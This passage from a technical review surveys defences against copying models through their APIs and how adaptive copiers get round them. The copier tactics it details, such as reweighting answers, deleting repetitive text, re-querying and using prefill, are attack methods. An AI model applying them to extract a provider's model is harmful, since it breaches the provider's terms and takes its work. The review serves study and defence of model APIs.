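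To see how much this matters, the researchers built a version that always returned the closest entry and sent it the same 50,000 queries twice. With 256 categories, 2,335 answers changed between the two rounds, and averaging the two answers reduced the copier's average error on those predictions from 0.300 to 0.193. Keeping the list in order removes this leak, so repeating a query gives the copier no new information.

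Tang and colleagues tested ModelGuard and earlier defences against several attacks. In the strongest attack, the attacker lists possible true predictions, works out what the defence would return for each, and averages the predictions whose outputs match the answer it received. A full list would be too long, so the researchers sampled candidates close to the true prediction. A real attacker would not know which candidates are close, so this test is harsher than an ordinary attack. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any attack produced. The version of prediction poisoning they tested kept the top label.

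| Classifier | Original's accuracy | Copy, no defence | Copy, prediction poisoning | Copy, Adaptive Misinformation | Copy, top label only | Copy, ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 200 bird species | 82.2% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| 100 categories of small pictures | 75.1% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
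| 10 categories of small pictures | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Prediction poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation gave almost no protection against the strongest attack. The result for prediction poisoning does not depend on the researchers' generous sampling, because an existing attack, D-DAE, also weakened that defence. D-DAE trains a network to undo the alterations, using examples from the attacker's own small models. For the classifier of 256 objects, it raised the copy's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2% against prediction poisoning, but only from 76.2% to 77.4% against Adaptive Misinformation. The evidence that a real copier could undo Adaptive Misinformation is therefore weaker.

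ModelGuard protected the classifiers about as well as returning only the top label, but it still gives customers approximate probabilities, which they can use to notice when a picture is unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector using these probabilities scored at least 0.8 when ε was 0.75 or lower, compared with 0.5 using labels alone. ModelGuard also added very little to the response time.

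However, ModelGuard does not protect the top label, and with ten categories the label was almost all the copier needed. The best copy was only 2.5 percentage points less accurate than with no defence. The bird classifier was harder to copy from labels, so ModelGuard reduced the copy's accuracy by nearly 16 points. The copiers in these tests were still using general photographs. A copier with its own bird photographs would get the same correct labels as a customer and might do considerably better.

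### MISLEADER

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from the objection that copiers may well have the same kind of data as customers. Their defence has no detector and treats all callers alike. It replaces the original classifier with one that should be equally accurate but harder to imitate.

During training, the defender simulates a copier. A copying network learns from the new classifier's answers, then the new classifier adjusts itself to make copying harder, and the two keep taking turns. If t is the original classifier, d the replacement and s the simulated copier's model, the defender looks for the d that minimises

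L(t, d) − λ L(s, d)

where L measures the disagreement between two models. The first term keeps the replacement close to the original on ordinary pictures. The second rewards it for disagreeing with the copier's model on cropped, flipped, distorted and recoloured versions of the training pictures, which stand in for the copier's queries. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims.

Cheng and colleagues trained three replacements with different network designs and returned the average of their predictions. Copies had been most accurate when the copier's network had the same design as the defender's, so the researchers expected a mixture to be harder to match. The provider has to train all three networks and run them all for every query.

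The experiments tested the defence on handwritten digits and on small pictures in 10 and 100 categories. Some copiers generated artificial pictures, and others used photographs from a collection similar to the training data. The table shows the results for small pictures. In the attacks with artificial pictures, all the copies used the same network design.

| What the researchers measured | 10 categories, no defence | 10 categories, MISLEADER | 100 categories, no defence | 100 categories, MISLEADER |
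|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from artificial pictures and probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| Copy from artificial pictures and labels only | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Copy from photographs | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy for customers | 94.9% | 95.5% | 76.7% | 78.2% |

Customers got slightly more accurate predictions, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to combining several models. The copies got much worse, especially those trained on probabilities and artificial pictures. A digit classifier copied this way was 11.8% accurate, little better than guessing among ten digits.

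Some of these attacks don't resemble what a real copier would do. To copy a classifier with 100 categories, the copier that used artificial pictures and probabilities sent 200 million queries, although the classifier was trained on only 50,000 pictures. Collecting 50,000 photographs and asking for their labels would be far cheaper. Labels also gave the copier better results than probabilities against MISLEADER, as they had against prediction poisoning.

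The tests with photographs come closer to the case that motivated the defence, but the copier's pictures were only similar to customers' pictures. None of the reported attacks used pictures from the same source. For ten categories, the defended classifier labels pictures from that source correctly 95.5% of the time, so a copier who sent them would get a slightly better training set than from the undefended classifier. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of a house-number classifier shows how well copying can work when the copier already has suitable pictures.

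MISLEADER could still make the probabilities misleading for that copier, but the copier could respond by discarding them. Cheng and colleagues tested copiers that used only labels, but they left copiers who adapt to the defence for future work. Such a copier might, for example, train several networks of different designs to match the defender's mixture.

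## Experiments with altered text from language models

Someone copying a language model usually receives text without probabilities, so a provider that wants to hinder the copy's training has to alter the words. Text can be altered more freely than a label, because a model can write a correct solution in many ways, and some may be less useful than others for training a copy.

The hope behind this work is that altered text can still be useful to a human reader but be poor training data for a student model. A pupil in the tutoring example reads one solution, follows the argument and perhaps checks the result. A student model is trained on thousands of solutions, and for every token the training program adjusts the model's weights to make that token more likely in that position. The pupil can skip an odd phrase, but the model learns it along with everything else, so an oddity that recurs in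 thousands of solutions could do real damage. The argument about identical channels doesn't rule this out, since it covers only what a copier could do with the text.

The experiments below used passive students, which train on the answers as received, with light filtering in one case. Libon and colleagues note that researchers in this field have generally sent each prompt once and trained on the answer. Copiers who adapt are harder to stop, and much of the protection shrinks against them.

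### Antidistillation sampling

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks the next token partly at random. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed shifting these probabilities towards tokens that would harm the training of any student model trained on the output.

As in prediction poisoning, the defender estimates the harm on a stand-in for the copier's model, here called a proxy student. The defender also needs test problems with worked solutions, and a measure of how badly the proxy predicts those solutions, called the loss. Training the proxy on each token in the vocabulary separately to see whether the loss rises would take far too long, because the process would have to be repeated for every token the teacher wrote.

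Savani and colleagues found a shortcut:

1. Before answering any queries, the defender calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would increase the loss fastest.
2. It makes two copies of the proxy. One has its weights moved slightly in that direction, which makes it worse at the problems, and the other has them moved the opposite way, which makes it better.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies calculate a probability for every candidate. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the better copy does, that token gets a positive harm score.
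4. The teacher raises the probabilities of tokens with high harm scores and then picks one as usual.

The shortcut works because, for small changes, two effects are proportional: how much training on a token increases the loss, and how much moving the weights to increase the loss makes that token more likely. The harm score is

harm = (log p_worse − log p_better) / 2ε

where ε is the size of the step in each direction. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

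exp(log p / τ + λ × harm)

where p is the teacher's original probability and τ is the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. The setting λ controls the strength of the defence.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "then" 30% and "perhaps" 10%. If λ × harm is 0 for "so", 0.5 for "then" and 1.5 for "perhaps", the probabilities become 39%, 32% and 29%. Doubling λ changes them to 18%, 24% and 59%, so the teacher now usually picks "perhaps", which was originally the least likely word.

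In the main experiments, the teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion, and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. The experiments therefore tested the defence on a kind of student it had not been designed around. The researchers compared the defence with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its text worse.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's score by 4% left the student at about 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by the same amount but brought the student's as low as 40%. In another comparison, where the teacher was more accurate, the student's score fell from 65% to 56% while the teacher's fell from 90% to 89%.

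The student learned the altered traces well, predicting them better as training went on, but it got worse at predicting normal traces on held-out problems. As a control, the researchers shuffled the harm scores among the tokens and reversed some of their signs. This gave evidence that the scores contained useful information and were not just adding noise.

Making distillation worthless required a much larger drop in the teacher's accuracy. In one test, the teacher's accuracy was down to 70% at a setting where the student did worse than it had without distillation. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. But Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative fall in a teacher's performance would probably be too much for a real service. At settings a provider could accept, the copier would probably still gain something.

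The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of whether customers could use the reasoning itself, for example as worked solutions that a tutoring company gives its pupils. To score the teacher, the researchers took its reasoning, added the opening words of a final answer and let the teacher complete the answer. A garbled explanation could therefore count as a success if the right number followed. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language although the question was in English, and Libon and colleagues often found repetitive passages.

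The defence is also slow because both copies of the proxy must process every token. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this roughly doubled the computation. A smaller proxy would add less computation.

### Retraining the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, built a defence into the teacher's weights by retraining only its last layer, which produces the logits. The training rewarded correct answers and also pushed the teacher's probabilities away from those of a proxy student. It applied this push only to reasoning tokens, to keep the final answers accurate. Training took 100 steps, and the new layer adds no time per token.

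A 7-billion-parameter teacher trained this way on school mathematics problems gained 1.5 points of accuracy on similar problems and lost 2.4 points on a science test. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma student did 22.7 points worse on the mathematics and 39 points worse on questions about everyday knowledge.

The researchers describe the baseline for those losses in two ways. In one place it is a student distilled from the undefended teacher, which would mean the defence removed some or all of the gain from copying. In another it is the student before any distillation, which would be a far stronger result because it would mean copying made the student much worse.

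The defence was also sensitive to the weight given to the second goal. When the researchers roughly tripled that weight, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell almost to zero. At the normal weight, the teacher's reasoning typically had more expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks. In a failure the researchers call rare, the teacher mixed languages and wrote nonsense before giving the correct answer.

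Extra checking can be expensive for customers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied DOGe to a different teacher at the stronger setting, just short of the point where the teacher's outputs collapsed. Its answers to 20 problems averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 without the defence, so a customer charged by the token would pay almost six times as much for the same solutions.

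### Rewriting the reasoning

Another approach is to let the teacher reason normally and then edit the trace. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) chose edits based on two differences between how people read and how language models train, in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*.

The first edit removes "self-talk", such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see". These words contain almost no information about the problem, but they have a large effect on training because the student model gives them low probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of p and only one other token is plausible, the size of the training signal is proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 5% produces a signal 19 times as large as one with a probability of 95%. Ding and colleagues found that the probabilities of self-talk stayed unusually low throughout training.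 Self-talk may also help a student learn when to check its work, since "Wait" often comes just before a correction.

The second edit moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. A language model writes from beginning to end and can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so a student model that learns this order has to guess each conclusion before working it out. People are used to this order because mathematicians often state a result before proving it.

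The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make the first set of edits, then trained a small model on these edits to do the same job. The small model added about 4% to the computation. The researchers also collected 124 judgements from 31 participants who compared traces. Most who compared edited traces with originals found them about equally informative, and participants clearly preferred the edited traces to summaries. The study did not test whether readers understood the solutions equally well, which matters more to a student.

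The table shows students' average scores across four tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Student's size | Trained on original traces | Trained on edited traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| 7 billion | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| 32 billion | 69.8% | 63.7% |

The edits hurt every student, but a copier could make up for the loss by training a larger student. The largest student did better with edited traces than the 14-billion-parameter student did with the originals. Using more data helped less than using a larger student. Moving from a collection of about 17,000 traces to one of 114,000 raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score by 6.1 points with original traces but only 1.3 with edited ones.

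In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the edits. In the simplest version, they told it to rewrite each trace to be less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. In a more elaborate version, a second language model proposed many instructions. The researchers trained proxy students on the traces each instruction produced, measured how much accuracy the students lost, and gave the results to the second model so it could propose better instructions.

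This method reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. That best-case reduction is much larger than the effect Ding and colleagues found. The rewritten traces were supposed to keep their meaning and read naturally, but Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting could considerably reduce their quality. As with antidistillation sampling, users may get a correct final answer without a useful explanation.

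*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of each trace, so the text stays coherent and the copier is less likely to notice. This makes sense because some sentences in a trace affect the answer much more than others.

Fang and colleagues (2026) took an information-theoretic approach in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. As Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe it, the defender learns a matrix that transforms the teacher's logits to minimise the conditional mutual information between them and the input, which is roughly what the logits reveal about the question beyond the answer itself. The aim resembles ModelGuard's for classifiers. The method is mainly relevant to APIs that return token probabilities, since a copier who receives only text has no logits to train on.

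### Changing style for suspected copiers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's own defence leaves ordinary customers' answers alone. If a detector judges a query to be malicious, the teacher answers in one of four distracting styles:

- informal notes, as if on a scratchpad
- a digression about an unrelated problem before the solution
- a wrong method, followed by a fresh start with the right one
- dense technical jargon

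To create each style, the researchers collected 200 pairs of ordinary and styled answers and calculated the average difference in the teacher's internal values. Adding this difference to the internal values as the teacher writes pushes its answers towards the style. The method needs no proxy student or retraining, and it is hard to override. In one demonstration, telling the teacher to use plain English cancelled a jargon style set by a written instruction, but not one set through the internal values. The provider chooses the style using a secret key and details of the request, so the copier can't predict it.

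The researchers distilled a Gemma teacher with 12 billion parameters into four students, after discarding answers that looped endlessly or never reached a conclusion. When the styles were mixed equally, three of the students lost about 9% to 11% of their accuracy on school mathematics problems, while the teacher lost little. The effect on multiple-choice tests was much smaller. With digressions alone, one student lost up to 32% on the school problems, even though the teacher did best in that style. Digressive text can therefore give the right answer and still train a student badly, although a reader would find the digressions irritating.

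The advantage over other defences comes from the detector, which the researchers assumed but did not build or test. When they altered half or fewer of the answers, the student models did about as well as with none altered. Performance dropped markedly only when 75% were altered. A copier who kept half of its queries from being flagged would therefore lose very little. The researchers also did not determine how much the defence would harm customers flagged by mistake, who might not know why their answers were full of jargon.

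Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that their defence, style switching, was about as effective as antidistillation sampling and DOGe, with fewer faults in the text. About 10% of the answers from antidistillation sampling contained repetitive loops and 19% had no final answer, compared with 0.5% and 1% for style switching. However, the comparison may be unfair to antidistillation sampling, because Ngo and Chattopadhyay paired a Gemma teacher with a Qwen proxy. The method combines the two models' scores token by token, but Gemma and Qwen models split text into tokens differently.

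The experiments also gave conflicting results about which students are most vulnerable. Ma and colleagues found that more capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they were better at learning the bad reasoning. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found larger losses in smaller students, and the largest student in Ding and colleagues' tests lost less than the student half its size. The conflict matters because a rival laboratory would probably train a much larger student than any of these.

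### DistillGuard

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang stored the answers, applied each defence to the same set and trained a separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on each resulting set. Random variation in the teacher's wording therefore couldn't explain any differences between the students.

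Three of the defences used another language model to paraphrase the answers, with increasing freedom to change the wording. Another three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Jiang produced the wrong answers by telling the teacher to solve the problem but reach the wrong result. One defence removed the reasoning but kept the final answer, and two cut off answers after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

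Jiang tested the students on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks; and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model marks from 1 to 10. The first column of scores below, calculated from the losses Jiang reports, shows how well the teacher's answers did on MATH-500 after each defence altered them, which is the quality customers would receive.

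| Defence | Teacher, mathematics | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Light paraphrase | 78.4% | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 |
| Medium paraphrase | 78.4% | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 72.2% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| 5% wrong answers | 75.4% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong answers | 68.4% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
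| 30% wrong answers | 60.0% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| No reasoning | 12.6% | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |
| 512-token limit | 68.2% | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| 1,024-token limit | 75.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 |

False answers did far more harm to customers than to the copier. Replacing 30% of the answers with false ones lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 18 points and the student's by only 1.2. Chance could easily shift a score on 500 problems by two points, so the student's drop may not be real. The student also scored higher than the altered teacher, which fits the theory that a learner can find the right rule despite scattered errors.

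The programming result is weaker evidence. Replacing 30% of the teacher's programs with wrong ones should have lowered the teacher's score by about 30%, but it fell by only about 1%. Jiang notes that many of the deliberately wrong programs still passed the tests. The student may therefore have trained on mostly correct programs. The student's apparent improvement, from 91.5% to 93.9%, is a difference of four tasks.

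False answers did steadily lower the conversation scores. But the language model that scored the conversations was also Jiang's starting point for the student, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

Removing the reasoning had by far the largest effect, cutting the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Jiang reports that the student scored lower than before training, and suggests that bare answers taught it to skip steps it needed. However, the same defence also cut the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the teacher had finished should have left its final answers as accurate as before, so either the deletion damaged many answers or the teacher had to answer without working anything out. In both cases the student may have trained largely on wrong or unusable answers, so the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of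 hiding correct reasoning. Commercial services that summarise or hide reasoning still let the model reason first, so their customers should not see such a fall in accuracy.

Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally too weak to prevent distillation. One problem with the evidence is how Jiang measures success, which is to divide the defended student's score by the undefended student's score. With 30% wrong answers, this gives 66.6/67.8, or 98%, which suggests that the copier lost almost nothing. But the student could already do some mathematics before it saw any of the teacher's answers, and a defence can't take that away. A better measure would divide the gains over the untrained student:

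(defended score − untrained score) / (undefended score − untrained score)

Jiang's results don't include the untrained student's score, which could change the conclusion. If that score was 50%, the copier kept 93% of the gain, but if it was 65%, the copier kept only 57%. If it was above 67.8%, training on the teacher's unaltered answers had made the student worse at mathematics, so there was no gain to protect. The same problem affects the programming scores, which were all about 90%, because the student may have scored close to that before training.

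The choice of student makes this more serious, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and so had less to gain from the teacher than a less capable model would. Real copiers also start with capable models, but using one here makes small changes in the gain hard to detect. The teacher and student were also from the same family, which Jiang acknowledges may make copying easier. The defences might do better against a student from another developer.

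Jiang also infers from the paraphrasing results that rewording an answer without changing its meaning or introducing errors leaves it just as useful for training, but offers this only as an observation about these experiments. In a counterexample from Ding and colleagues, edits that preserved almost all of the information lowered students' average scores by 6 to 12 points. The results may differ because Jiang's paraphraser was not instructed to make the text harder to learn from, and because the teacher's reasoning mode was off, which probably left little self-talk to remove. The harm to a student seems to depend less on how much of the wording changes than on whether the changes affect something the student needs to learn.

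## Tests against copiers who adapt

Most students in these experiments were passive. A real copier can look at the answers first, then delete the damaged parts, concentrate on the most useful examples or ask some questions again. In 2026 researchers tried such methods against antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher towards tokens that should harm a student's training. The defence was much weaker against these methods than it had been against passive students.

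### Choosing which answers to learn from

Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a contest in which the provider moves first. The provider chooses the released teacher, π_rel, which must stay close to the reference teacher, π_ref. The copier then collects answers from π_rel and decides how much weight to give each one in training. The weighted answers form a new training distribution, π_eff, which can't include any answer the teacher never gave.

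Each answer y to a question x has a value, v(x, y), which measures how much training on it would help the student. The provider tries to make the average value of the training examples as low as possible, knowing that the copier will then make it as high as possible:

min over π_rel of [ max over π_eff of the average of v(x, y) ]

The parameter ε limits how far π_rel can move from π_ref, and ρ limits how far π_eff can move from π_rel. If ρ is zero, the copier can't favour any answer, and the student is passive.

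Whatever the measure of value, each side's best reply to an opponent who stands still has a simple form:

Copier: π_eff(y|x) ∝ π_rel(y|x) × exp(η v(x, y))

Provider: π_rel(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(−λ v(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The copier multiplies the weight of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's value, and the provider multiplies the answer's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with that value. The numbers η and λ set how strongly each side reacts and depend on the limits ρ and ε.

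Suppose a copier has three solutions with values of 4, 2 and 0, and η is 0.5. A passive copier would weight them equally, while an adaptive copier would give them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

The copier can estimate the values without knowing how the defence works, but it needs some problems for which it already has good solutions, perhaps from a textbook. At each training step, it works out which change to the student's weights would most improve performance on those problems. An answer gets a high value if training on it would push the weights in that direction. In the experiments, clear worked solutions got high values, while answers that broke down into one endlessly repeated word got low ones.

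In the full contest, the provider should plan for a copier who picks out the best answers. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies exists, and that the provider should worry more about a few very useful answers than about many slightly useful ones. However, the defences they tested use the simpler rule above.

### Product-of-Experts

Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's formula, with value measured by the effect on a proxy student's weights. Allouah and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure, which is how much more likely the teacher is than the proxy to give an answer:

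v(x, y) = log π_ref(y|x) − log π_stu(y|x)

Here π_stu is the proxy student. A high value suggests that the answer contains something the teacher has learned and the proxy hasn't. Putting this measure into the provider's formula, and writing γ for λ, gives

π_rel(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−γ) × π_stu(y|x)^γ

This defence is called Product-of-Experts because it multiplies the probabilities of two models. In practice, it works one token at a time and runs one copy of the proxy instead of two.

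Suppose the teacher is choosing the next step in solving an equation. It gives "factorise" a probability of 70%, "expand" 25% and "guess" 5%, while the proxy, a smaller model, gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. If γ is 0.65, the released teacher blends the two and chooses "factorise" 25% of the time, "expand" 55% and "guess" 20%. "Factorise", which the proxy rarely chooses, has become much less likely, so the answer is less instructive for a student. But paying customers get the same blend, so they also see more guessing.

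### The gap between passive and adaptive students

The main experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student as the original tests of antidistillation sampling. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each experiment was run three times, with settings chosen so that the two defences left the teacher about equally accurate.

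| Problems and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9 |
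| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered a passive student's score by 23 points but an adaptive student's by only 5. It also lowered the teacher's score by 5 points, so it harmed customers about as much as it harmed a copier who chose examples carefully. Product-of-Experts lowered the adaptive student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by 6.

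Reweighting made no difference when the teacher was undefended. The adaptive copier also had solved problems to guide it, but if that extra information had been the main cause of the improvement, the undefended result should have improved too.

The MATH results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. The student solved only about 15% of the problems even without a defence, which leaves little room for differences to show. Against Product-of-Experts, the gain from reweighting is not much larger than the variation between runs. The difference between the two defences on GSM8K, 51.5% versus 49.5% for the adaptive student, could also be due to chance.

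The difference in compute is clearer, and Product-of-Experts had other practical advantages. When the researchers switched to a proxy half the size without adjusting the strength, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21% under antidistillation sampling and 78% under Product-of-Experts. A language model also rated how easily a reader could check the reasoning, and Product-of-Experts scored higher on both sets of problems. These ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings of 30 traces.

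The copier in these experiments only changed how much weight it gave to answers it already had. A copier that also cleaned the text or sent more queries could have recovered more, so the adaptive scores are a lower bound on how much can leak.

### Cleaning up and asking again

Libon and colleagues divide a copier's resources into three parts: the query budget, the features of the API, and the data budget, which is the number of different questions the copier has. Earlier tests usually set the query budget equal to the data budget, but the two can differ, because writing good new questions can be expensive while repeating an old one costs only the price of a call.

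The experiments used the same three models and a fixed data budget of 5,231 GSM8K questions. The query budget ranged from one to four times that number. The experiments also compared an API that accepts only a prompt with one that also allows prefill, where the caller writes the start of the reply. They tested five strengths of antidistillation sampling, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

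The copier's easiest improvement was to delete the repetitive passages that antidistillation sampling often produces, which a simple program can do without extra queries. Students trained on the unedited text did worse than before distillation at the higher sampling strengths, but those trained on the cleaned text improved at all five strengths.

Allouah and colleagues' reweighting method worked better than discarding whole answers. When they discarded every answer with obvious faults, a passive student gained only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling, and reweighting beat that filtered student by almost 16 points. An answer with a garbled ending may still contain a good solution, and deleting only the garbled part keeps it.

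With the query budget still at 5,231, Libon and colleagues also tried repeating the questions that had produced wrong answers. This helped little, because every repeat meant leaving out a new question. At the three lowest strengths, however, doubling the budget brought students almost to the accuracy they would have reached if the teacher had used ordinary random sampling. Extra queries hardly helped when the teacher used ordinary sampling, so most of this gain came from undoing the defence.

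Prefill added about 5 percentage points at every budget. With larger budgets, students recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at all five strengths, even though the copier supplied only one ordinary word. The defence has the most effect when the teacher's probability is spread over several tokens, and a sensible opening concentrates it on fewer. A provider could remove prefill, but the result shows that a defence tested on one API may fail on another.

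### The matched-utility budget

It is hard to know how many queries a fair test should allow a copier. Libon and colleagues base the number on how many a customer would need. If a defence spoils some answers, customers who need good ones will have to ask again, and a copier on the same API can do the same. The matched-utility budget is therefore the number of questions multiplied by the average number of queries a customer needs to get a correct answer.

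Suppose a defence makes one answer in five useless, chosen at random each time. The tutoring company sends its 10,000 questions and gets about 8,000 usable solutions. It asks the other 2,000 again and gets about 1,600 more, then repeats the remaining 400, and so on. Each usable solution takes 1.25 queries on average (1/0.8), so the full set takes about 12,500 queries.

The company needed 12,500 queries to get the 10,000 good solutions it was paying for. A copier who makes the same number of queries also gets 10,000 good solutions, and both pay 25% more than they would without decoys. A test that gives the copier only 10,000 queries would be misleading, because the copier would get 8,000 good solutions and the defence would seem to have removed a fifth of the training data.

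A stronger defence makes the budget larger. If it spoils half of the answers, each good one takes two queries on average, so the copier's budget doubles. In the experiments, the matched-utility budget restored nearly all of the students' lost accuracy at the higher strengths, where customers would also have had to ask again most often. The true budget would have been somewhat larger, because the researchers calculated the average only from questions that the teacher got right within 16 attempts.

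In practice, the argument about identical channels means that the company and the copier can both check an answer and ask again if it is bad. Asking again helps only if they can recognise a bad answer and a repeat may produce a better one. Fixed decoys stay the same on every repeat, so both would end up with 8,000 solutions.

GSM8K makes checking unusually easy because it includes the correct answers. A customer who had those answers wouldn't need to query the model. The experiment therefore applies better to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as equations or programs that must pass a test, than to open-ended questions. Without a check, the customer and the copier would both need majority votes, which take more queries.

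The matched-utility budget may also be too generous or too strict for some customers, because it counts any answer with the right final result as good. Someone who wants only the result will stop at such an answer, while a copier may also want a clean reasoning trace and need more attempts. The tutoring company needs clean reasoning too, so its budget would be closer to the copier's.

### Whether a copier can recognise altered traces

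All of these methods are easier to use if the copier knows something is wrong. *Hiding in Plain Sight* examines how conspicuous different alterations are. On 2,470 MATH problems, it compares a teacher's ordinary traces with traces from antidistillation sampling and with traces that had up to ten influential sentences deleted.

| What they measured | Ordinary traces | Ten sentences deleted | Antidistillation sampling |
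|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 1,307 | 1,024 | 1,535 |
| Tokens that only repeat earlier ones | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Badly repetitive traces | 1.0% | 0.7% | 59.5% |
| Traces with a correct final answer | 56.0% | 56.0% | 36.3% |

Antidistillation sampling produced the longest traces but the least real content. More than half of the traces were full of repetition, which a copier could notice without a sophisticated detector. However, this setting was so strong that it removed about a third of the teacher's correct answers, a loss that a commercial provider would be unlikely to accept. The weaker settings that Allouah and colleagues used should produce fewer repetitive traces.

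The researchers call these influential sentences thought anchors. Many of them state a plan or express a doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", similar to the self-talk that Ding and colleagues removed. An early version of the method identified such sentences by their opening words. Deleting up to 10 per trace lowered one student's MATH score from 20.9% to 18.2%, and deleting up to 50 lowered it to 15.8%.

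Altering fewer positions lowers the limit on how much evidence of tampering each answer can give on average. If the provider adds random noise to the teacher's logits at k positions, and the squared size of the noise averages σ² at each, the altered text's Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary text is at most kσ²/2. This divergence measures the average evidence one answer gives to someone who knows what ordinary answers look like, so halving the number of altered positions halves the limit.

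If each answer gives only 0.01 units of evidence, a copier can't tell whether a particular answer is altered. But 10,000 answers give 100 units, which could be enough to show that a defence is running. The copier would first need a good idea of how the teacher behaves without the defence, which it may not have.

Noise is also hard to tune. Weak noise rarely changes which token the teacher chooses, and strong noise inserts words that don't fit the sentence, so the researchers deleted whole sentences instead. They prove a similar limit for deletions, but it grows with the amount of earlier text that influences each token. When thousands of earlier tokens influence each one, the limit is too loose to guarantee that the gaps would go unnoticed.

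On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, a language model rated the quality of ordinary traces at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Deleting 5 sentences lowered the rating to 4.0 and deleting 30 lowered it to 2.0, while antidistillation sampling scored 1.9 even at the weakest setting tested. With 30 deletions, the text also became about 14 times as hard for another language model to predict, which a copier could easily measure. Yet the deletions did not lower the students' accuracy at all on this test, which suggests that the students did not need the missing sentences.

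The researchers also let a copier ask each MATH question four times and keep one answer. Against antidistillation sampling, this raised a small student's score from 7.9% to 11.0%. Against ten deletions, the score stayed at 11.9%, and a more elaborate way of choosing and cleaning the answers lowered it to 9.0%.

Repeating a question helps a copier when the damage varies between answers, because the copier can keep asking until it gets a good one. It helps much less when the provider removes the same kind of sentence every time. But the deletions had also done less harm to begin with, and students trained on the shortened answers still scored slightly higher than those that had overcome antidistillation sampling. Each result comes from one training run, so a difference of a point or so could be chance.

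### Rewriting the collected text

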